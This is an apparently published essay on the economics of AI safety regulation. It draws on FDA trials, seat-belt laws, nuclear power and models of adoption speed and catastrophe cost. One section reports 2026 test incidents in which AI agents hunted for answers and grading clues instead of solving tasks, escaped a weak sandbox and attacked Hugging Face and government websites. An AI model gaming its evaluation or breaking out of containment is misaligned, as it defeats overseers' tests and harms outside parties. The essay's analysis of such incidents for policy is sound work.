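The FDA's usual standard allows a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, looked for the standard for each disease that does the least total harm to patients. They counted the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects, the harm from rejecting a good one, and the harm to patients in and outside the trial while it runs.

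They measured harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). In American data, harm averaged 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Rejecting a good drug is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a bad one for pancreatic cancer, but only about 0.7 times as harmful for prostate cancer, since most prostate cancer patients live a long time with existing treatments.

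Call this ratio *R*. A trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and luck makes the measured difference vary. Let *d* be the difference an effective drug would make on average, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the variation due to luck). If the drug has an even chance of working, a trial of a given size does the least harm when the agency approves any drug that beats the comparison group by at least

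*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*

standard errors. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the bar sits halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and from a good one. As rejecting a good drug becomes more harmful, the bar drops.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. The bar is 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60, and a useless drug would pass more than a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 4.34. The bar is 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25, and a useless drug would pass only about 1.2% of the time. The published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), puts these chances at 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 calculations, the usual 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of 25 deadly diseases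 and too lax for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions that every drug has the same average side effects, although some are much more dangerous, and that half of all drugs that reach a trial work. If only one in ten treatments for pancreatic cancer worked, the best standard for a trial of the same size would let through between 8 and 9% of useless drugs instead of 28%, which is still more lenient than 2.5%.

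The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what people knew before it. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency treats a prior as information from before the study, not as a subjective belief. The same standard could apply to economists who expect AI safety rules to fail. They would have to identify which earlier rules support that expectation.

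Delay can also lead people to choose worse alternatives. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that patients waiting for the FDA to approve a treatment often turn to potentially unsafe and ineffective ones outside its control. He also finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy, so a delay of even a few months can be very harmful during a pandemic.

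### Seat belts and risky driving

Peltzman's other famous study, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), challenged car safety rules. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled out almost all of this benefit. The result he could put forward "most confidently" was that the rules had not affected the death rate (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

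Peltzman argued that people take more risks when they feel safer. Suppose the new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by a sixth. If drivers then drive less carefully and have 20% more crashes, their overall risk of dying is unchanged. Pedestrians get no protection from a padded instrument panel, so about 20% more of them would die. Peltzman found signs that the rules had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. If he was right, the rules did not reduce deaths overall.

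Other researchers soon criticized Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* found his equations too unstable to use for prediction. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* corrected his treatment of motorcycles and other factors, and found that regulation had reduced deaths among people in cars without affecting pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the safety equipment far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

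Seat-belt laws allowed a better test because American states adopted them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They could compare what happened after a state passed a law with what happened over the same years in states without one.

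Cohen and Einav also dealt with a problem that had misled earlier researchers. People are more likely to buckle up where roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison can make seat belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this, they looked only at the changes in seat-belt use that the laws caused. A law raised use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Each extra percentage point saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which should have risen if belted drivers were more reckless, did not increase significantly.

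Seat-belt laws saved lives, but fewer than the government had expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat-belt use from 68 to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal estimate was 5,536. One possible reason for the gap is that cautious people, who already have fewer crashes, are the most likely to obey the law.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. They found that laws with stronger enforcement cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%, while the evidence for weaker enforcement depended on the statistical method. Most of their tests showed no effect on deaths among people outside vehicles. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four tests showed a rise in these deaths after states switched from weak to strong enforcement. Some drivers may therefore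 take more risks, and *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most earlier tests had found the same. Peltzman's claim that the extra risk cancels the benefit has not held up for seat-belt laws.

### What the official tallies count

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) examined the costs and benefits of US federal vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By the agency's own estimate, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths (*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). According to Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study*, the agency also estimates that they prevented 49 million injuries and brought society $17.3 trillion in total benefits.

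An agency that estimates the benefits of its own rules has a reason to overstate them. It also has to guess what would have happened without the rules, since some buyers would have paid for seat belts and airbags anyway. If 40% of cars would have had a device without the rule, the rule saved at most the lives that the device saved in the other 60%. The federal estimate for seat-belt use was about two to four times as high as Cohen and Einav's. Even if every figure in the tally were four times too high, which is a harsh assumption, the standards would have prevented about 215,000 deaths and brought benefits of more than $4 trillion.

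The White House's Office of Management and Budget reports to Congress on major federal rules of all kinds, and its totals have usually shown benefits well above costs. But most of the figures are forecasts that agencies made before their rules took effect, when they were trying to justify them. A few clean air rules account for much of the benefit, so the total is a poor guide to a typical rule. Many rules have no dollar estimate at all, often because nobody knows how to value what they protect.

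Such tallies are still hard to reconcile with a general expectation that safety rules cost more than the harms they prevent, but they provide much weaker support for any particular new rule. If one rule has a net benefit of $100 billion and nine others each have a net cost of $5 billion, the ten together have a net benefit of $55 billion, even though society would be better off without the nine.

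### Nuclear power and modified crops

People often cite nuclear power as a useful technology that safety rules destroyed. The cost of building American nuclear plants rose several times over in the 1970s and 1980s, and utilities cancelled many of them. Safety rules were partly responsible. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators ordered changes to plants still under construction, so workers had to redo finished work. But interest rates were also very high, managers often organised the work badly, and companies kept changing their designs instead of repeating one that worked.

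Someone who only compared costs before and after the rules would attribute all of this to the rules. If the price of a plant rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, and safety rules are responsible for $1 billion of the increase, abolishing them would bring the price down to $3 billion, still three times what it was. The causes also overlap, because a rule that delays a plant by two years adds two years of interest, which costs far more when interest rates are high.

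The most serious criticism of the nuclear rules is that they caused deaths by leading utilities to burn coal instead, since coal smoke kills people every year. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, or 10 deaths a year on average. A safety rule cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, or one death a year on average. Suppose also that a coal plant of the same size kills 100 people a year through air pollution. The rule then saves 9 lives a year if the utility still builds the reactor, but causes 90 more deaths a year if it builds the coal plant instead. It does more harm than good if it raises the chance that the utility chooses coal by more than about 9 percentage points.

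A safety rule can backfire this way even when it makes the product it covers much safer. It happened here because governments were strict about a rare accident that would have made headlines and lenient about deaths that nobody noticed. Stricter limits on coal smoke would have removed much of the problem. An AI safety rule could backfire similarly if it pushed users from a well-tested model to a riskier one that the rule did not cover.

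Genetically modified crops are a clearer case of excessive caution, at least where officials regulate the breeding method instead of the resulting crop. Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and most governments let farmers plant the results without the reviews they demand for a crop with a single added gene. Scientists developed Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A, around 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for farming until 2021, and a court cancelled the permit in 2024. Early varieties also had technical problems, so regulation doesn't account for the whole delay. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children every year, but a regulator who blocks the crop is unlikely to be blamed for that harm.

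### Airlines under two regulators

For several decades, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' fares, routes and entry, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its predecessors dealt with safety. The board shut out new competitors, as Stigler had noted, and fares were lower on routes within California and Texas, which the board did not control, than on similar routes between states.

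Accident rates kept falling after 1978, when Congress ended most of the board's controls but kept the safety rules. If high fares had been paying for safety, accidents should have become more common as new airlines cut costs. The continued fall is strong evidence that the board's controls were not needed for safety. It is weaker evidence that the FAA's rules caused the improvement, since jet engines, better navigation and the airlines' fear of scaring off passengers also helped. The FAA could also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

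Controls on fares and routes give existing companies what they want almost by definition, because they limit competition directly. A safety rule can do the same, but showing that it does takes more than evidence that companies lobby the agency. In the drug hearings, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader said that industry put 1,000 times as much pressure on the FDA as consumer groups did, while the commissioner complained that Congress was pushing the agency to reject drugs. Both kinds of pressure could exist, and neither man showed which one had changed the FDA's decisions.

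A convincing case for capture would show what the public needed, how the rule departed from it, and what the industry did to cause the difference. Peltzman had good reason to look for capture in the 1962 amendments but did not find it. He wrote that the amendments had not hurt drug companies but were difficult to explain as a disguised cartel. By his account, patients lost and nobody gained much, so the amendments were a government failure but not an example of capture. He admitted that this made their political popularity puzzling.

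### Harms that leave a record

Anyone can make regulation look good or bad by choosing the cases. Critics can cite nuclear power and Golden Rice, while supporters can cite seat belts and the ban on leaded petrol. Even a fair sample of past rules would mostly cover harms that are frequent, visible and survivable, because researchers can measure those. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people in vehicles died on American roads each year. A law that prevented 5% of those deaths would save about 1,750 people a year, enough to show up in the statistics within a few years.

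Frequent harms also let governments correct their mistakes. Four states passed seat-belt laws, repealed them and brought them back within about two years, and the FDA changed its reviews of heart drugs after critics compared them with Britain's. Both corrections depended on having something to compare. Regulators who are too strict can see what their patients are missing by looking at a more relaxed country, and those who are too lax can count the victims. People can't learn this way from a disaster that has never happened, or from one that would affect every country at once.

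Even Kelsey's success is known only because other countries sold thalidomide. If every regulator had blocked it before any pregnant woman took it, nobody would have known that it caused deformities, and a study like Peltzman's would have counted the absence of a new sedative as a loss.

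## Whether to regulate early or wait for evidence

Economists who distrust regulators often advise governments to wait until AI causes an identifiable harm and then write a rule against it. Cowen gave another reason to wait in a post of 22 October 2026 favouring light regulation, writing that "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger" (quoted in EconoTimes).

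Cowen counts the amount of regulation, not the harm it does or prevents. Suppose rules that are too light cost a country $20 billion a year for five years, and rules that are too heavy then cost it $20 billion a year for 50 years. The losses of $100 billion and $1 trillion add up to $1.1 trillion rather than offsetting each other. Cowen may instead mean that the industry should achieve as much as it can before the heavy rules arrive. That is sensible advice if the early years bring more benefit than harm, which people who fear a catastrophe doubt.

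Other writers recommend waiting for different reasons. Cochrane expects people to deal with harms as they appear. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed President Biden's AI order in 2023 and preferred "learning on the fly, dealing with specific issues as they manifest". But he also thought a large federal research programme on AI safety was worth considering (Pethokoukis 2023). Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

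Waiting for evidence works if harms come with warning and society can still respond after the first ones. Both conditions usually hold for fraud, faulty products and lost jobs, but neither is certain for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (September 2026) makes this objection to waiting in its title, and concludes that slowing innovation would be hard but right.

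### A model in which slow adoption is best

Economists have built formal models of this choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might be disastrous. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

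In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology (N) instead of the old one (O) this year. The square brackets contain the total loss if a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back to the old technology. This loss is the old output the sector has given up for good, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output. Here *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new output, *g* is each technology's growth rate, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. Three probabilities scale the loss down: *μ*, the current chance that a disaster is coming; *λ*, the yearly chance that it arrives if one is coming; and *η*, the chance that the sector can't switch back.

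Acemoglu and Lensman start *μ* at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and set *λ* at 5% and *η* at one half. *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. In one example, a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output, and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year while the old one grows by 2%. In year 20, the old technology produces $89 for every $100 the new one would produce. Switching would gain $11 but carry an expected loss of $39, so the sector should wait. By year 40 the gain is $21 and the expected loss is $15, so it should switch. The whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt the technology.

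In this model, if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small share of them.

The result depends mainly on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. If damages were smaller than the sector's output, adoption should be faster when growth is faster, although gradual adoption would still be best. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the disaster and people's knowledge of it depend on the passage of time, not on how widely people use the technology.

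The model suits a lasting economic harm better than extinction. In it, a disaster hurts only the sectors that have adopted the technology, so slow adoption protects the rest. An engineered virus, however, would kill people who had never used AI, and protecting them would require limits on developing or releasing dangerous AI systems, not just on how many industries use them. The model also assumes that confidence in the technology's safety grows as time passes without a disaster. That is questionable for AI, because a safe record with today's systems is weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

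In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They show that a government could improve the outcome with a "sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and keeps the most dangerous ones out until a set date. Officials would need to know roughly which uses are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous they are.

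### Gans's reply: people learn by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes one assumption and gets a different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that people find out about harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

Suppose AI brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods but also does $300 billion of damage in each if it turns out to be harmful. A country with no way to learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Now suppose full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the country can stop if it is. If the chance of harm is 40%, the country loses $20 billion on average in the first period. But it has a 60% chance of learning that AI is safe and earning another $100 billion in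 the second, for an average gain of $60 billion. Trying AI is therefore worth $40 billion on average, and it stays worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 50%.

The answer changes if the country can't stop using AI once it starts. At a 40% chance of harm, it should not start. At 30%, it does best by adopting AI in about 58% of possible uses, which yields $30 billion on average, compared with $20 billion for full adoption. At 35%, a country that couldn't learn from a trial would not adopt AI at all, but a trial in about 46% of uses is worthwhile because of what it reveals.

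The table gives Gans's general results for the first period, relative to a world in which nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

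Learning in a laboratory therefore removes the reason to hurry. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in a trial as outside it, but less well where the harm depends on how people react. A test can't easily show how AI will affect students' motivation over several years, or how a new social media algorithm will affect its users once everybody has it.

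Gans writes mostly about misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity, and says that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general AI than the kind available when he wrote. Two of his assumptions fail for catastrophes. He assumes that the planner is still there in the second period to use what was learned in the first, and that damage grows in proportion to use, so a trial half the size risks half the damage. But a single copy of an AI model could be enough to design a virus. Biologists could test such a model in private first, so nobody would release it to find out whether terrorists could use it.

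Several economists propose ways to learn about AI's risks while limiting exposure to them. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether an algorithm needs a sandbox trial, then use the results to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing risky algorithms is not enough, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

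### A limit on speed

AI developers learn both by building larger systems and by waiting to see what existing ones do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They favour an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company can expand a technology in each period. The regulator changes the cap as it learns. For example, it might let companies double the size of their largest training runs each year, then allow faster growth if tests are reassuring, or no growth after an accident.

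Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best such limit gives society the strongest worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. The company in their model is too keen to expand, because it bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gains. If even this company chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have a reason for caution that society would share, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going faster. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later, as it would with the other policies that give the same guarantee.

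The regulator in this model wants what is best for society, can measure the technology and can stop any company that exceeds the cap. A public choice economist would question the first assumption most. Every review of the cap gives companies a chance to lobby, and a captured agency might raise it whenever the leading company came close to it.

A fixed rule would give lobbyists fewer chances, but Hayek's followers would expect it to suit the technology badly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) tests this with 13 imaginary technologies that differ in how productive safety research is and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. Committing to a fixed rule before knowing which technology was the real one made outcomes only slightly worse in ten of them. In those ten, computing power spent on safety did not also make the models more capable. The risk of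 catastrophe can still be high even under the best fixed rule.

### Callander's race

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, thinks the models of learning leave out politics. In *The Race Between Policymakers and the Rise of a New Interest Group* (2025), he accepts Gans's view that people mostly learn about AI by using it. But he argues that as the industry grows, it gains the power to block whatever rules the government comes to want as it learns. Gans treats AI adoption as either reversible or not, whereas in Callander's account it becomes harder to reverse every year.

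This makes Olson's logic a reason to regulate early. Callander says an industry's political power depends on how many votes there are in its companies and among their suppliers, where those votes are, public sympathy, and money. He reports that the cryptocurrency industry was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, though it had little of this power ten years earlier. The existence of Leading the Future, the committee that opposes state AI laws, suggests that AI companies learned from the cryptocurrency industry.

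Slowing AI adoption may not give officials enough time to regulate it. Suppose officials understand AI's harms only after 60% of businesses use it, but the industry becomes too powerful to regulate once 40% do. Halving the speed of adoption delays both events, but the industry still becomes too powerful before officials understand the harms. To regulate in time, officials have to learn more from each year of use or stop the industry from turning its size into political power.

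Callander suggests two ways to do the second. Congress could create a dedicated agency early, or clearly assign the job to an existing one, so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator. He asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. Congress could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and the most popular products. Rival companies might then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about one another's technology.

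Callander argues that early movers can also lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then copy those methods to avoid a political fight, and other approaches, some perhaps safer, go untried. This complicates his advice to act early, because a standard written now would probably suit the current leaders best. His proposals mostly avoid the problem because they call for choosing who will regulate before settling the rules. But an agency with authority and no settled rules has the wide discretion that Ball and Cochrane fear.

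The history of the internet industry offers some support for Callander. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress never properly regulated search, cloud computing, app stores or the trade in personal data, and that the companies that came to dominate these markets now control much of what AI depends on. They compare this to "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make later changes to a program harder. But this is only one case, and an industry's growth can also create opponents, including a worried public and the professions that Ball expects to lobby against AI.

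### Do rules ever go away?

A government may be unable to remove early rules that turn out to be mistakes. When a group of researchers and executives proposed a six-month pause in 2023, Cowen (2023) asked in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* what proof would allow work to resume, and warned that politicians might extend the delay indefinitely. The best-known general version of this fear is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and afterwards shrank only part of the way back, partly because people had got used to its new role. Writers call this pattern a ratchet.

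If laws could never be undone, sceptics of early regulation could use Acemoglu and Lensman's argument themselves, to argue that a government should learn more before passing one.

AI rules have not shown a ratchet effect so far. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he had also recommended this policy. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days before the deadline postponed them to December 2027, according to EconoTimes, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI inside already regulated products.

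Governments' priorities changed just as quickly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) describes a Canadian government task force on AI strategy in which only four of the 30 members focused on safety, while the rest were there to discuss growth.

These cases are easy tests of the ratchet. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and the European rules had not yet taken effect, so few people had come to depend on them. An established agency with thousands of staff would be harder to remove, but Congress did abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board after four decades. The Hoover Institution podcast with McLaughlin also covers successful deregulation in Idaho, Virginia and British Columbia.

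Whether a rule lasts probably depends on who profits from it. Compulsory audits create an industry of auditors who will lobby to keep them, while a duty to report test results creates few defenders. Congress could guard against this with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire after, say, five years unless legislators renew it. But if Callander is right, the AI companies will be much stronger by then, and a sunset clause will give them an easy way to end a rule that works.

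### The warnings of 2026

Several AI agents acted on outside computer systems during tests in 2026, which provides some evidence about whether warnings come in time. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier 2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models on cybersecurity problems. The models looked for the answers online, and for clues to how the researchers would grade them, instead of solving the problems. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, but its controls were too weak. With nobody monitoring them and plenty of time and computing power, the models eventually broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

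Other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

People who favour waiting can point out that a dangerous kind of behaviour became public before it caused a catastrophe. But the incidents weaken one of their assumptions. Gans assumes that the only drawback of learning in a laboratory is delay, but these tests harmed outsiders before the models were released. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened before that stage. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee how companies run their experiments.

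Ajeya Cotra of METR, the research group that investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure people would get such a clear warning before it was too late. The percentage is an impression, but her doubt about future warnings is easier to defend, because people notice clumsy escapes more often than skilful ones. If incidents become rarer, developers may have built better sandboxes, or the models may have become better at avoiding detection. In the second case, Acemoglu and Lensman's rule that no news is good news would mislead a regulator.

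Governments responded mostly without binding rules. Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies on 29 September, and the White House later told developers to hire outside auditors. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main bills. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, about two years after the incidents became public.

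Waiting for evidence is safe only if the time between a clear warning and an irreversible disaster is longer than the government takes to act. A two-year delay may be acceptable for harms that build slowly, but it would be too long if the next serious escape came six months after the first. Congress could shorten the delay by passing a law now with restrictions that take effect automatically when a model fails a test, like those Opt suggested for models that help create viruses. Companies would bear little of the cost until a model failed.

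## How to weigh regulatory failure against a catastrophe

One calculation can cover both the economists' worry that an AI safety rule will fail and the campaigners' worry that AI will cause a catastrophe. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe without the rule
- *L*, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- *C*, the full cost of the rule, including the damage from capture and the benefits of AI that people forgo
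- *q*, the chance that the rule works
- *r*, the share of the risk it removes if it works
- *b*, the share it adds, on average, if it doesn't work

The rule is worth having if

*p* × *L* × (*q* × *r* − (1 − *q*) × *b*) > *C*

The bracket is the share of the risk that the rule removes on average, after allowing for the times it makes matters worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. When US agencies assess safety rules, they usually value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $13 million per death, the loss would be about $4,420 trillion. Suppose also that a rule costs $1.55 trillion over ten years, or roughly half a percent of GDP. A pessimist about government might give the rule a 20% chance of working and expect it to remove only 10% of the risk if it did. If the rule never backfires, it removes 2% of the risk on average. These numbers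 are illustrative and ignore discounting.

The rule is worth having if the chance of a catastrophe is above about 1.75%. At 1%, its benefit is about $0.88 trillion (1% × $4,420 trillion × 2%), well below its cost, and at 2% the benefit rises to about $1.77 trillion. Someone who expects four out of five such rules to achieve nothing can therefore still have a good reason to support one.

The sums are easier to judge per person. At a 2% risk, the rule cuts each American's chance of dying by 1 in 2,500 and costs each of them about $4,560 over ten years. A total loss of $4,420 trillion is about 150 times the country's GDP, so nobody could pay it. The $13 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, and it makes sense only for small changes in risk, such as this 1-in-2,500 reduction.

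The next table shows the rule's benefit in trillions of dollars, before subtracting its $1.55 trillion cost, for different chances of a catastrophe and amounts of backfire.

| Chance of catastrophe | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1% | *b* = 2.5% | *b* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 2% | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0 | −1.77 |
| 5% | 4.42 | 2.65 | 0 | −4.42 |
| 10% | 8.84 | 5.30 | 0 | −8.84 |

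A large potential loss can justify an expensive rule. If the rule cost three times as much as expected, or $4.65 trillion, it would still be worth having at a 10% risk with no backfire. But if *b* is 2.5%, the harm from failures cancels the good from successes. The rule then has no net benefit on average, so it isn't worth its cost however large the potential loss is.

Even a little backfire can bring *b* to 2.5%, for example if nine out of ten failed rules do nothing and the tenth raises the risk by a quarter. When only one rule in five works, a success has to remove more than four times as much risk as the average failure adds. Arguments about cost therefore matter much less than arguments that government adds to the danger, whose proponents have not estimated *b*. Past safety rules don't provide an estimate either, because they mostly dealt with frequent harms and researchers still dispute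 whether some of them backfired at all.

### Deaths from delayed medicine

Opponents of AI rules often point out that delay kills people too. Furman, for example, would count cancer deaths from slower drug discovery as a cost of regulation. These deaths belong in *C*, valued at $13 million each, the same as deaths in a catastrophe.

Deaths from delayed medicine can easily change the answer. At a 2% risk, the rule in the example prevents 136,000 deaths on average, and its $1.55 trillion cost is equivalent to about 119,000 deaths. If that cost leaves out delayed medicine, the rule is no longer worth having once the delay causes more than about 17,000 deaths. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose AI is about to produce treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths, and the rule delays them by a year. The delay then causes 30,000 deaths, equivalent to $390 billion, and raises the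 break-even risk from 1.75% to about 2.2%.

Someone who expects AI to transform medicine should use a far larger figure. If the treatments would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would result in 1.5 million more deaths, a loss valued at $19.5 trillion, and the rule would be worth having only if the risk is above about 24%. A three-week delay for testing would result in about 87,000 more deaths, and the break-even risk would be about 3%. The result therefore depends heavily on how long the delay lasts and whether the rule delays medical tools or only the general models that might be dangerous. But an AI system able to halve the death rate within a year would also be unusually powerful, so people who expect such large medical benefits have reason to expect a larger *p* as well.

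Broughel describes how rules can also cause deaths by leaving people with less to spend on staying well, as rules that raise energy prices can do. *Rules for Robots*, his 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends "risk-risk analysis", in which a regulator compares the risks a rule reduces with the risks it increases. If every $100 million of lost income led to one extra death, the rule in the example would cause 15,500 deaths, which would use up nearly all of its margin at a 2% risk. Adding these deaths to the full $1.55 trillion would count some of the harm twice, though, because people value income partly for the better health it buys.

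### How much to pay for less risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, also starts from the value of a life. He sets it at $10 million, which implies that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, it could justify spending around 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works.

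Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activities to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison leaves out that people stayed at home in 2020 because they could see others dying, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

He then builds a model to allow for spending that works badly. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in about a third of them the optimal amount is zero because the risk is low or the money does little good.

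These recommendations look much too high given Jones's own valuation of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count the cost of one year's spending but the benefit of ten years' spending. With this corrected, it would take ten times as much risk to justify each level of spending, so 15.8% of GDP would be right for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and nothing for a 1% risk. Jones still writes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers. With the correction, that would hold for a 5% risk but not for the baseline.

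The corrected model's results are fairly close to the worked example's. In Jones's baseline, spending $1.55 trillion would remove about 1.8% of the risk, nearly the same as the 2% assumed for the rule, and both fail at a 1% risk. But Jones models spending, not regulation, and assumes that more of it can only lower the risk, which amounts to setting *b* to zero in the formula. A wasted research grant probably does little harm, but a bad law might do more.

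Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach more alarming results. They ask what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. In their baseline, if the danger comes all at once when AI takes over, the planner should develop the technology only if that chance is below 0.28%. The threshold is so low because people value additional money less as they get richer. With the baseline level of risk aversion and the usual formula for how people value consumption, quadrupling someone's income gives them half the added satisfaction that unlimited income would.

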